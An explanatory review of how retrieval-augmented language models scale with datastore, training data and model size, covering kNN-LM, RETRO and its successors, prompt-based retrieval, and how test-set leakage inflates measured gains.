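# How retrieval-augmented language models improve with datastore size, training data and model size

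## Background: a language model with a searchable memory, and how scaling is measured

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text in an external collection while it answers. Most language models have no such collection and rely on what is stored in their parameters (or weights), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers therefore call them parametric models. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write a parametric model as y = f(x), where the output y depends only on the input x, and a retrieval-augmented model as y = f(x, z), where the output also depends on the retrieved text z. The external collection is called the datastore. The retriever picks a few short passages from it, and the generator, a language model, reads those passages and writes the answer.

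Developers improve parametric models largely by increasing the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). With a retrieval-augmented model, they can also increase the size of the datastore, R, also measured in tokens. The controlled experiments on R mostly use generators with a few billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the frontier models of December 2026, so applying the results to frontier systems is an extrapolation.

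### Scaling without retrieval

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work starts from:

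L(N, D) = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀

The constant L₀ (they write E) is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A·N^(−α) is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B·D^(−β) is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties are power laws, so each doubling of N or D reduces the corresponding penalty by a constant fraction. Increasing N can't fully make up for a limited D, or vice versa. Even with unlimited training text, a model with N parameters would still have a loss of L₀ + A·N^(−α).

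Training compute, C, can be estimated from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 2N arithmetic operations to run one token forward through the network, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio of the two stayed between 0.99 and 1.10.

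Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size (N), data (D) and compute (C), provided the other quantities are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that a growing compute budget should go mainly into bigger models, with N rising as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for every run, which makes short training runs look worse than they need to be. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) on the same compute budget as the existing model Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on nearly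 every evaluation, including the exam-style test MMLU, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

The constants in the formula were less reliable than the conclusion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and refitted the formula. The original fit was wrong because the optimiser stopped too early, and rounding β in the printed paper added to the error.

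| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The best split of a compute budget minimises the loss while holding 6ND fixed, which gives the condition α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β). The original constants give roughly 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found a further ambiguity in how the original study counted parameters. The possible readings differ by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stays near 20 under all of them. The ratio is more reliable than the separate constants, because the standard error on B is 1293, more than half of B.

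With the corrected constants, Gopher has a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of about 0.13, for a loss of 2.00. Its loss was therefore due more to a shortage of training text than to a shortage of parameters. For Chinchilla, the two penalties are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each, and the loss is 1.97.

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers deliberately train many models far past this ratio, because a small model with long training is cheap to run. D/N therefore varies widely in practice. This matters for retrieval because a generator with a high D/N has already had more chance to learn the information a datastore could provide.

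### One question through a retrieval system

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers it describes the actor Sala Baker, known for playing the villain Sauron.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of December 2018, removed tables and lists, and cut the rest into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. An encoder, a neural network that maps text to a list of numbers, turned each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. They then built an index, a data structure for quickly finding the stored vectors closest to a new one.

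When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. More elaborate scores exist, but this one keeps question and passage separate until the last step, so the system can compute the passage vectors once and reuse them for every question. Training on pairs of questions and relevant passages adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of matching pairs and lower the rest. As a result, "bad guy" can end up close to "villain". BM25, the standard method of keyword search, has trouble here because the passage never uses the words "bad guy".

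The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages. Answer coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of these passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, coverage with k = 20 was 78.4%, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Some systems then use a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retrieved passages.

Finally, the system places the passages before the question and the generator writes its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* with a 400-million-parameter generator, joining one passage at a time to the question and combining the resulting predictions. The generator also has knowledge in its weights, so answer coverage is not a hard ceiling on the system's accuracy. On Natural Questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no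 retrieved passage contained the answer.

The basic pipeline has changed little since. The simplest system in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cuts text into chunks of at most 100 tokens, ranks them by cosine similarity to the query (the dot product after scaling every vector to length one) and adds the highest-ranked ones to the prompt until they reach a limit of, say, 10,000 tokens. Scaling studies usually fix the number of passages instead. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, use three passages of 256 words, and Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, use five of 900 tokens. The generator therefore reads the same small amount of text however large the datastore is. Growing the datastore from a billion tokens to a trillion changes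 which passages rank highest, and it helps only if the new ones are better.

A language model can use retrieved text in three ways. The first is to place the text in the prompt, and *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) uses the simplest version of this, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. RETRO, the system in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), encodes the passages separately and adds cross-attention layers in the middle of the network that let the generator's internal state draw on them. The kNN-LM in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) finds earlier contexts that resemble the current one and mixes the tokens that followed them into the generator's output probabilities.

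Each method has a drawback, as Asai and colleagues explain. Text in the prompt takes up space and compute every time, cross-attention requires changes to the architecture and more pretraining, and mixing output probabilities requires an index entry for every token. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) reports that the per-token method needs a 570 GiB datastore for 652 million tokens of Wikipedia, while text passages with a keyword index need about 5 GiB for the same tokens. Most of the recent scaling experiments put text in the prompt, which works with any generator.

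### Perplexity, accuracy and exact match

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The losses of 2.00 and 1.97 above correspond to perplexities of about 7.4 and 7.2. Perplexities can be compared fairly only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Their measure, which they call gold-answer perplexity, scores only the reference answer, given the question and any retrieved passages.

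Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. On a multiple-choice test, evaluators commonly take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. When the model has to write the answer itself, the usual measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer. Evaluators generally remove differences in capitalization and punctuation before comparing the two.

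Users care about accuracy, but it is hard to fit a curve to. Suppose a larger datastore raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10%. The loss on that answer falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3. If a wrong answer still has a probability of 30%, accuracy does not change, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the datastore had no effect. Singh and colleagues had this problem in experiments with generators of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Exact match on two sets of factual questions was nearly constant, and they could not fit a stable law to it. On the same questions, their formula predicted gold-answer perplexity with average errors of 5.6% and 10.2%. However, perplexity does not measure how probable the wrong answers are. It can improve without the right answer ever becoming the most likely one, so a law for perplexity is not enough to predict accuracy.

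The same few tests recur in this literature. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. TriviaQA contains trivia questions from the web, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that each have a single, checkable answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions. A retrieved passage can contain the answer to a Natural Questions item, but for a MATH problem it usually contains at most a similar problem or a useful theorem, and the generator still has to work out the solution.

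### The third quantity

The formula L(N, D) does not account for text that a model can consult without having trained on it. Shao and colleagues proposed treating the amount of such text as a separate scaling dimension. Adding such text takes less compute than adding training data, because indexing a token takes a single pass through a small encoder, while training on it takes 6N operations.

It is less clear where R belongs in the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested in passing that retrieval effectively increases the number of training tokens, by a factor of about ten in the case of RETRO. If that were its only effect, R would change only the data term, and no datastore could make up for a generator with too few parameters. But a datastore might also hold facts that a small generator has no room to store, which would also reduce the size penalty. Its benefit might also shrink as the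 generator learns the same facts in training. Scaling studies therefore need to measure how far the loss L(N, D, R) falls as the datastore grows, whether accuracy improves as well, and how much of the gain depends on the generator's size and training.

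## The first scaling curves: kNN-LM and RETRO

In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues published one of the first curves of perplexity against datastore size, using their kNN-LM with datastores of up to 3 billion tokens. Two years later, the RETRO paper extended the range to 1.7 trillion tokens. In both cases, perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew. Few later systems use either design, partly because lower perplexity often didn't produce better answers, and partly because putting the retrieved text in the prompt gave most of the benefit with less work.

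### How a kNN-LM makes a prediction

A kNN-LM starts from an ordinary trained language model. To build the datastore, developers run the model once over a collection of text and store one entry for every token. Each entry's key is a vector of 1,024 numbers from the model's last layer, which represents the text before the token. The entry's value is the token itself.

When the system has to predict a new token, the model turns the current context into the same kind of vector, and a search finds the k stored keys closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. Each neighbour then votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours have more weight:

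p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ e^(−d), summed over the neighbours whose next token was y

Here d is the squared distance between the stored key and the current vector. A token that followed none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero. The last step mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

p(y) = λ·p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y)

The weight λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers tune on held-out text.

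One test sentence describes a singer's first operatic performance, "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the search returns only three neighbours, at the invented distances below.

| Next token | d | e^(−d) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| opera | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
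| Carmen | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

For "Carmen", p_kNN is 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755. With λ = 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.314, and the loss on this token falls from 1.79 to 1.16. In the real system, with 1,024 neighbours, p_kNN for "Carmen" was 0.624, which gives a final probability of 0.28.

Mixing also limits the damage from a bad search. When λ is 0.25 and no neighbour has the right next token, p_kNN is zero and the final probability is 0.75 times the model's own. This raises the loss by 0.29, which is the most it can rise. A good match can reduce the loss by much more. For the word "honour" in a sentence about Anzac Day, the model's own probability was 0.025. The search found a nearly identical sentence in the datastore, and mixing raised the probability to 0.27, cutting the loss from 3.7 to 1.3.

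### More text without more training

Khandelwal and colleagues first tested a datastore containing only text the model had already seen in training. For a 247-million-parameter model trained on WikiText-103, a standard collection of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, the datastore reduced test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. On a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89.

*Generalization through Memorization*, the kNN-LM paper, tested whether searching a text could replace training on it. It compared a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia with one of the same size trained on all 2.87 billion. The first model could search a datastore built from all 2.87 billion tokens.

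| Training text | Datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | none | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | none | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

With a datastore of 1.6 billion tokens, kNN-LM already outperformed the model trained on all 3 billion tokens. Perplexity was still falling at a datastore size of 3 billion tokens, the largest tested. The best λ also rose with datastore size, because a larger datastore is more likely to contain a close match.

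These conditions favoured retrieval. The model trained on 100 million tokens had only about 0.4 distinct training tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that are optimal for a fixed amount of training compute, so it had a lot left to learn about Wikipedia. The datastore and the test articles also came from the same source. On books, a Wikipedia-trained model had a perplexity of 34.84. Adding a datastore of books reduced this to 20.47, with the best λ at 0.65, but a model trained on books did much better, reaching 11.89.

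### Why the kNN-LM works, and where it fails

Surprisingly, a model improves when it searches its own training text. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. To test whether memorisation alone could explain the gain, they trained a model until it predicted its training text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

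*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) tested which parts of kNN-LM lower perplexity. For a model with 268 million parameters, adding a datastore of its own training text reduced perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. Part of this gain did not depend on retrieval. A standard model predicts from the output of its last layer, while kNN-LM takes its keys from an earlier point in that layer. The researchers replaced the datastore with a small trained table, with one vector per vocabulary word, that made a second prediction from the earlier point. Mixing this with the standard model's prediction recovered about 55% of the gain.

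The search method and the temperature also affected perplexity. To save time, kNN-LMs use an approximate search that sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours. Exact search gave a worse perplexity, 19.74, and Xu and colleagues think this is because approximation keeps the system from fitting its training text too closely. Adjusting the temperature, a number that makes p_kNN flatter or more peaked, changed perplexity by up to 3.7%.

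However, the trained table can't entirely replace the datastore. Enlarging the table to nine vectors per word did not help, while perplexity fell almost linearly as the datastore grew from 5% to 100% of the training text.

Lower perplexity did not make the kNN-LM better at answering questions. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One datastore had 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other had 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. Here are the results for Llama-2-7B:

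| Test | No datastore | Wikipedia, news and reviews | Mathematics textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Perplexity on mathematics text | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Natural Questions | 23.18 | 22.53 | 21.14 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 |

Each datastore improved perplexity on its own kind of text and made it worse on the other. Either datastore lowered scores on both sets of questions, and even a datastore of mathematics textbooks lowered scores on arithmetic problems. The other two models changed less, mostly for the worse. Performance on simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, improved slightly.

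The datastores were small, so they may have lacked many of the answers. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues arranged for the correct answer always to be among the neighbours of Llama-3-8B. Perplexity on the answers to Natural Questions fell from 113 to 8.9, but the score only rose from 23.6 to 46.4. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, it rose from 25.1 to 49.9. One of these questions asks for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and was a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours supplied actors from *Stargate SG-1*, but the method doesn't check whether they were also in *Twin Peaks*. Each neighbour separately adds to the probability of a next token, and the model never receives the retrieved text as input.

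The method also does little for rare words, although Khandelwal and colleagues had expected rare facts and names to benefit most. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) compared p_kNN with p_LM for GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using a datastore of about 117 million tokens. For words and word pieces that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, p_kNN was lower than p_LM on average, so mixing it in made the prediction worse. The model gave "FreeBSD", which occurred six times, an average probability of 0.320, while the neighbours gave it 0.029. The neighbours raised the probability of "Song", which occurred 67,141 times.

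The problem was the search, which more than half the time returned no correct neighbour among 1,024 for tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The keys of rare tokens are widely scattered among the keys of other tokens, and compression distorts them more than the keys of common tokens. A larger datastore would hold more examples of each rare word and might reduce the problem, but Nishida and colleagues did not vary the datastore's size.

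### RETRO: one vector for every 64 tokens

A kNN-LM also needs a lot of storage. It stores 1,024 numbers for each token, so the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia take up 15 terabytes. RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues presented in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, searches 1.75 trillion tokens. These would take up about 6,600 terabytes at the same rate, but RETRO stores only one vector for each chunk of 64 tokens. This takes 215 gigabytes for Wikipedia and 93 terabytes for all of MassiveText, a collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code.

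Compression can shrink the kNN-LM's vectors too. Khandelwal and colleagues reduced each one to 64 bytes in their search index, a small fraction of its full size. But a kNN-LM datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens would still have 1.75 trillion entries, compared with about 28 billion for RETRO. The kNN-LM would also have to search its datastore for every token it predicts, while RETRO searches once per chunk.

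Each chunk's key is the average of the vectors that BERT, an existing text encoder, produces for the chunk's tokens. BERT is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while RETRO trains, so the developers can compute all the keys once and look up the neighbours of every training chunk in advance. If the retriever were trained along with the generator, the stored keys would go out of date.

RETRO handles a text of 2,048 tokens as follows:

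1. It divides the text into 32 chunks of 64 tokens.
2. For each chunk, the search finds the k stored chunks with the closest keys. It returns each of them together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, since the continuation is often the useful part.
3. A small encoder network with two layers turns the retrieved tokens into vectors.
4. While the generator predicts the next chunk, cross-attention layers let it draw on those vectors.

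The neighbours of chunk 5 help to predict chunk 6. They can't help with chunk 5, because the search needs the whole chunk as its query. The first chunk therefore gets no help. During training, the developers also excluded neighbours from the same document, because they could have revealed the text that the model had to predict.

The cross-attention step calculates

CA(h, E) = softmax(E·K·Qᵀ·h)·E·V

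where h is the generator's vector for the current token, E has one row for each retrieved token, and K, Q and V are matrices that the model learns. The softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each retrieved token gets a weight according to how well it matches h, and the result is a weighted average of information from all of them. The generator adds this to its internal state and continues through the remaining layers. It can therefore process what it retrieves, whereas a kNN-LM only adjusts the final probabilities.

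### RETRO's three curves

Borgeaud and colleagues varied model size, datastore size and the number of neighbours. They measured bits per byte, the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so that the choice of tokens would not affect the comparison.

**Model size.** The RETRO team trained ordinary models of about 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and RETRO versions with 8% to 30% more. RETRO did better at every size by a roughly constant amount, which the team compared to the gain from having about ten times as many parameters. The gain was largest on Wikipedia articles and general web pages, where the datastore held similar documents and some of the benefit came from copying. It was smallest on a set of news summaries, because the article given to the model already contained everything needed for the summary. On the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, RETRO with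 7.5 billion parameters beat Gopher, with 280 billion, on most of the test sets. On mathematics problems and chat logs, it did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval.

**Datastore size.** RETRO increased the datastore from 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia to 1.7 trillion tokens of MassiveText without retraining the model, and performance improved greatly. With Wikipedia alone, RETRO was only about as good as a kNN-LM on WikiText-103, so its main advantage was that it could use a much larger datastore. But this curve does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger datastores also contained different kinds of text and, by covering more of the web, were more likely to include near-copies of the test documents.

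**Number of neighbours.** All the RETRO models used two neighbours per chunk in training. At test time, the 172-million-parameter model improved with up to 10 neighbours, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved with up to 40. Performance got worse beyond that, perhaps because the additional neighbours were less relevant. Larger models were evidently better at picking out useful text from a longer list.

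If RETRO's gain was constant across model sizes, the datastore was worth a larger multiple of the parameters in larger models. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, ten times the parameters would reduce the loss by about 0.38 for a model with 150 million parameters, but only by 0.10 for one with 7 billion. The datastore would also have to be reducing something other than the size penalty, which shrinks as the model grows. The formula was fitted to models trained on different text, so these figures are only a rough guide.

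RETRO was less impressive at answering questions. After further training on Natural Questions with 20 retrieved passages, the 7.5-billion-parameter model answered 45.5% of questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary model without retrieval. FiD, an existing system that also processed retrieved passages with an encoder, scored 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that RETRO relied too little on its encoder's output.

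### RETRO++ and InstructRetro

The RETRO team did not release its code or weights, so Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system from scratch in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*. Their models had 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters and used a datastore of 330 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models without retrieval on the same text. Retrieval reduced perplexity from 17.76 to 12.99 at the smallest size and from 10.18 to 8.10 at 1.5 billion parameters, but training took about 25% more GPU time.

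The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Across nine standard tests, such as choosing the most plausible ending to a story, the average gain was between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points at every model size. Most of these tests require little factual knowledge, so a large gain would have been surprising. But on HellaSwag, which the researchers counted as knowledge-intensive, the smallest model gained 4.9 points and the largest lost 1.7.

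The original design sends all retrieved passages through the encoder. The most useful result came from a simple variant called RETRO++, which puts the best passage directly into the generator's input, before the question, and sends the rest through the encoder. The table shows exact match on Natural Questions for the largest models after training on the task.

| System | Best passage in the prompt | Exact match |
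|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no retrieval | no | 36.1% |
| RETRO | no | 40.9% |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | yes | 50.9% |
| RETRO++ | yes | 54.1% |

Putting retrieved text in the prompt raised the ordinary model's score by 14.8 points. Pretraining with retrieval and adding the encoder contributed another 3.2 points.

Many of the same researchers then built a much larger version in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They started from an ordinary model with 43 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention layers, which brought the model to 48 billion parameters, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens while retrieving from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues had already shown that developers can add retrieval to a finished model by training only the new layers, on 3% as much text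 as the original run. The InstructRetro researchers trained all the weights instead, which worked better. The whole process took 2.58% more GPU time than training the ordinary model on the same number of tokens.

InstructRetro's perplexity results are the strongest evidence that the benefit of RETRO lasts as models grow. RETRO models had lower perplexity than ordinary models with four times as many parameters, and their advantage over ordinary models of the same size did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. Accuracy again did not follow perplexity. On Natural Questions without task-specific training, RETRO was clearly ahead at 2.25 billion parameters, but the advantage faded in the larger models. The paper attributes this to the models' inability to follow instructions. RETRO's advantage returned after both large models were trained on examples of instructions and good responses,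 a step called instruction tuning.

The encoder was also no longer needed. With five retrieved passages in the prompt, the ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 37.0% on Natural Questions, while the RETRO model scored 38.6% with its encoder and 38.9% without it. Over eight sets of questions, RETRO's average advantage over the ordinary model was 6% with the encoder and 7% without it. The team had disabled the encoder during instruction tuning, which favours the results without it. Even so, most of the gain from training with retrieval was evidently in the model's ordinary weights. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to make better use of text in its context.

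### The move to the prompt

Ram, Levine and colleagues argued in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* that developers had not adopted systems like RETRO because they required a new architecture and special training. They instead placed one retrieved passage of about 100 words before the text and left the model unchanged, which also works for models available only through a company's API. They found passages with BM25 keyword search and searched again every four tokens. This improved the perplexity of GPT-2 models with 110 million to 1.5 billion parameters by as much as making the models two to three times larger would have.

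The prompt has limited space, especially in the models of that time. *REPLUG* (2023) avoids this limit by running the model once for each of the k retrieved documents and averaging the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to documents that resemble the input. This requires k runs of the model instead of one.

A model also has to be able to use the passages it retrieves, and Asai and colleagues point out that models trained without retrieval often use additional context poorly. In the RETRO++ experiments, placing the best-matching stored chunk before the test questions reduced an ordinary model's average accuracy to about 24.5%, less than half of what the larger models scored without the chunk. The researchers attributed this to the chunks often being irrelevant and the model relying on them too much. The same kind of model benefited greatly from retrieved passages after training on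 the task.

### Does the gain shrink as the generator grows?

RETRO's gain was roughly constant, which was encouraging, but several other experiments suggest otherwise. Subtracting the logarithms of the published perplexities gives the reduction in loss, which is easier to compare across model sizes than perplexity. All the rows below use Wikipedia text except the second, which uses text held out from the training collection.

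| Method and source | Reduction in loss, smallest generator | Reduction in loss, largest generator |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM (Xu and colleagues) | 0.21 (82 million parameters) | 0.08 (774 million) |
| RETRO, rebuilt (Wang and colleagues) | 0.31 (148 million) | 0.23 (1.5 billion) |
| Prompt, GPT-2 (Ram and colleagues) | 0.24 (110 million) | 0.19 (1.5 billion) |
| Prompt, LLaMA (Ram and colleagues) | 0.12 (7 billion) | 0.03 (33 billion) |

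The rows can't be compared with one another because the test texts, datastores and units differ, but within each row the larger generator gained less. LLaMA was trained on Wikipedia, so its larger versions may have memorized more of what the datastore contained. That can't explain the results for GPT-2, whose training text excluded Wikipedia.

Even when retrieval reduces loss by less in larger models, the reduction can be worth many parameters, because adding parameters also helps less as models grow. Ram and colleagues found that retrieval let a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model match the 66-billion-parameter version, a larger multiple than they found for the small GPT-2 models. Whether retrieval seems to help less as models grow therefore depends partly on whether one measures its benefit in loss or in parameters.

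InstructRetro remains the main exception, since its gap in perplexity persisted up to 48 billion parameters. Its datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens was several hundred times larger than the Wikipedia collections in the prompt experiments, which may be why retrieval still helped its larger models. None of these experiments varied model size, training text and datastore size independently, and none used a generator comparable to the frontier models of December 2026, so they can't show whether the gain would persist at that scale.

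## How much of the gain is copied text

A larger datastore is more likely to contain the text used to test the system. A generator can then do well by copying, so a curve of perplexity against datastore size partly measures how many test documents have copies on the web. This problem, called leakage or contamination, also affects parametric models, which can memorize test documents in training. Retrieval makes it worse because the generator can read the copy during the test.

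Retrieval is often meant to enable copying. The retriever finds a passage that states a fact, and the generator repeats it. But copying distorts the results when the passage duplicates the test document, or an exam question with its answer, because a new document or question would have no such duplicate in the datastore.

### RETRO on WikiText-103

A table in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* shows the problem. Borgeaud and colleagues trained an ordinary model on WikiText-103, added RETRO's retrieval layers and tested the result on Wikipedia articles. The last five rows of the table differ only in the datastore.

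| Datastore | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| MassiveText, 1% sample | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| MassiveText, 10% sample | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| MassiveText, all | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

Wikipedia alone was more useful than a mixed sample more than four times its size, presumably because the test articles come from Wikipedia. Within MassiveText, the first tenfold increase in datastore size reduced the loss by 0.31 and the second by 1.34. If the loss followed a power law, the second reduction would be smaller. Borgeaud and colleagues say that the perplexity of 3.92 is partly due to overlap with the test articles that their filter missed.

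Leaked copies of test articles would produce this pattern. If MassiveText contains one copy of a test article, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it, and a 10% sample has a 10% chance. The number of leaked articles therefore grows in proportion to the datastore, and most of them appear in the last tenfold increase.

The RETRO team had tried to prevent leakage by removing the test articles from the Wikipedia part of the datastore, along with any document whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test document was at least 0.8. This similarity is the number of 13-word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. This filter can miss a copy inside a longer page. If a page contains all 1,000 sequences of a test article and 2,000 others, the similarity is only 0.33.

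One leaked test article was about the actor Daniel Radcliffe. The datastore contained nearly the same text with small differences in formatting, so the neighbours retrieved for one chunk included most of the next chunk.

RETRO's main curve for datastore size, measured on C4 web pages, also gets steeper at the end. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the datastore from 2 billion to 180 billion tokens improved the score from 0.78 to 0.75 bits per byte. Another tenfold increase, to the full datastore, improved it to 0.66. C4 partly overlaps with MassiveText, though less than WikiText-103 does. Leakage may not be the only cause of the steeper gain, since a larger datastore also contains more passages that are relevant without being copies.

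### Scoring only the text without close copies

To find out how much of the gain came from leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues divided the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten closest neighbours of each chunk from the training data. They then found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any neighbour. Dividing the length of this run by the length of the chunk gives the overlap r, which is 0 for a completely new chunk and 1 for one that appears in full. The filtered score counts only chunks with an overlap of at most α:

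bpb(α) = (total loss in bits on chunks with r ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

At α = 1, this is the ordinary score, and at α = 0.125 it covers only chunks that share at most 8 consecutive tokens with a neighbour.

On C4 and WikiText-103, including chunks with more overlap improved both RETRO and the ordinary models, but it improved RETRO more. RETRO was still better when overlap was capped at α = 0.125. On the news summaries, which were not in the datastore, its advantage was about the same at every value of α. The team concluded that leakage explained only a modest fraction of the gain.

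*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* also tests RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited in September 2021, after the data was collected. In the article on the novel *Great Circle*, retrieval made the name of a magazine that reviewed it, *Publishers Weekly*, much easier to predict because the name appeared in the retrieved passages, which is a legitimate use of retrieval.

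RETRO beat the ordinary model on these articles at every model size, but by less than on C4. On C4, RETRO with 425 million parameters scored 0.77 bits per byte, slightly better than the ordinary model with 7 billion (0.78). On the new articles it scored 0.73, worse than the ordinary model with 1.3 billion (0.71). Retrieval therefore helped as much as a more than 15-fold increase in parameters on C4, but less than a fourfold increase on the new articles. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since an older datastore also contains less text relevant to recent events.

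### Which words improve

In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) argued that the 8-token limit was too high because even a few shared tokens can explain a large gain. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and a datastore of 52 billion tokens, then compared the loss on each token with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on code and by 3% on Wikipedia.

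They sorted the tokens by how much of the preceding text also matched a neighbour. Suppose each word is a token, a test text begins "published by Harper in", and a neighbour contains "published by Harper on". "Harper" has an overlap of 3, because it and the two words before it match. If "in" appears nowhere in the neighbours, its overlap is 0.

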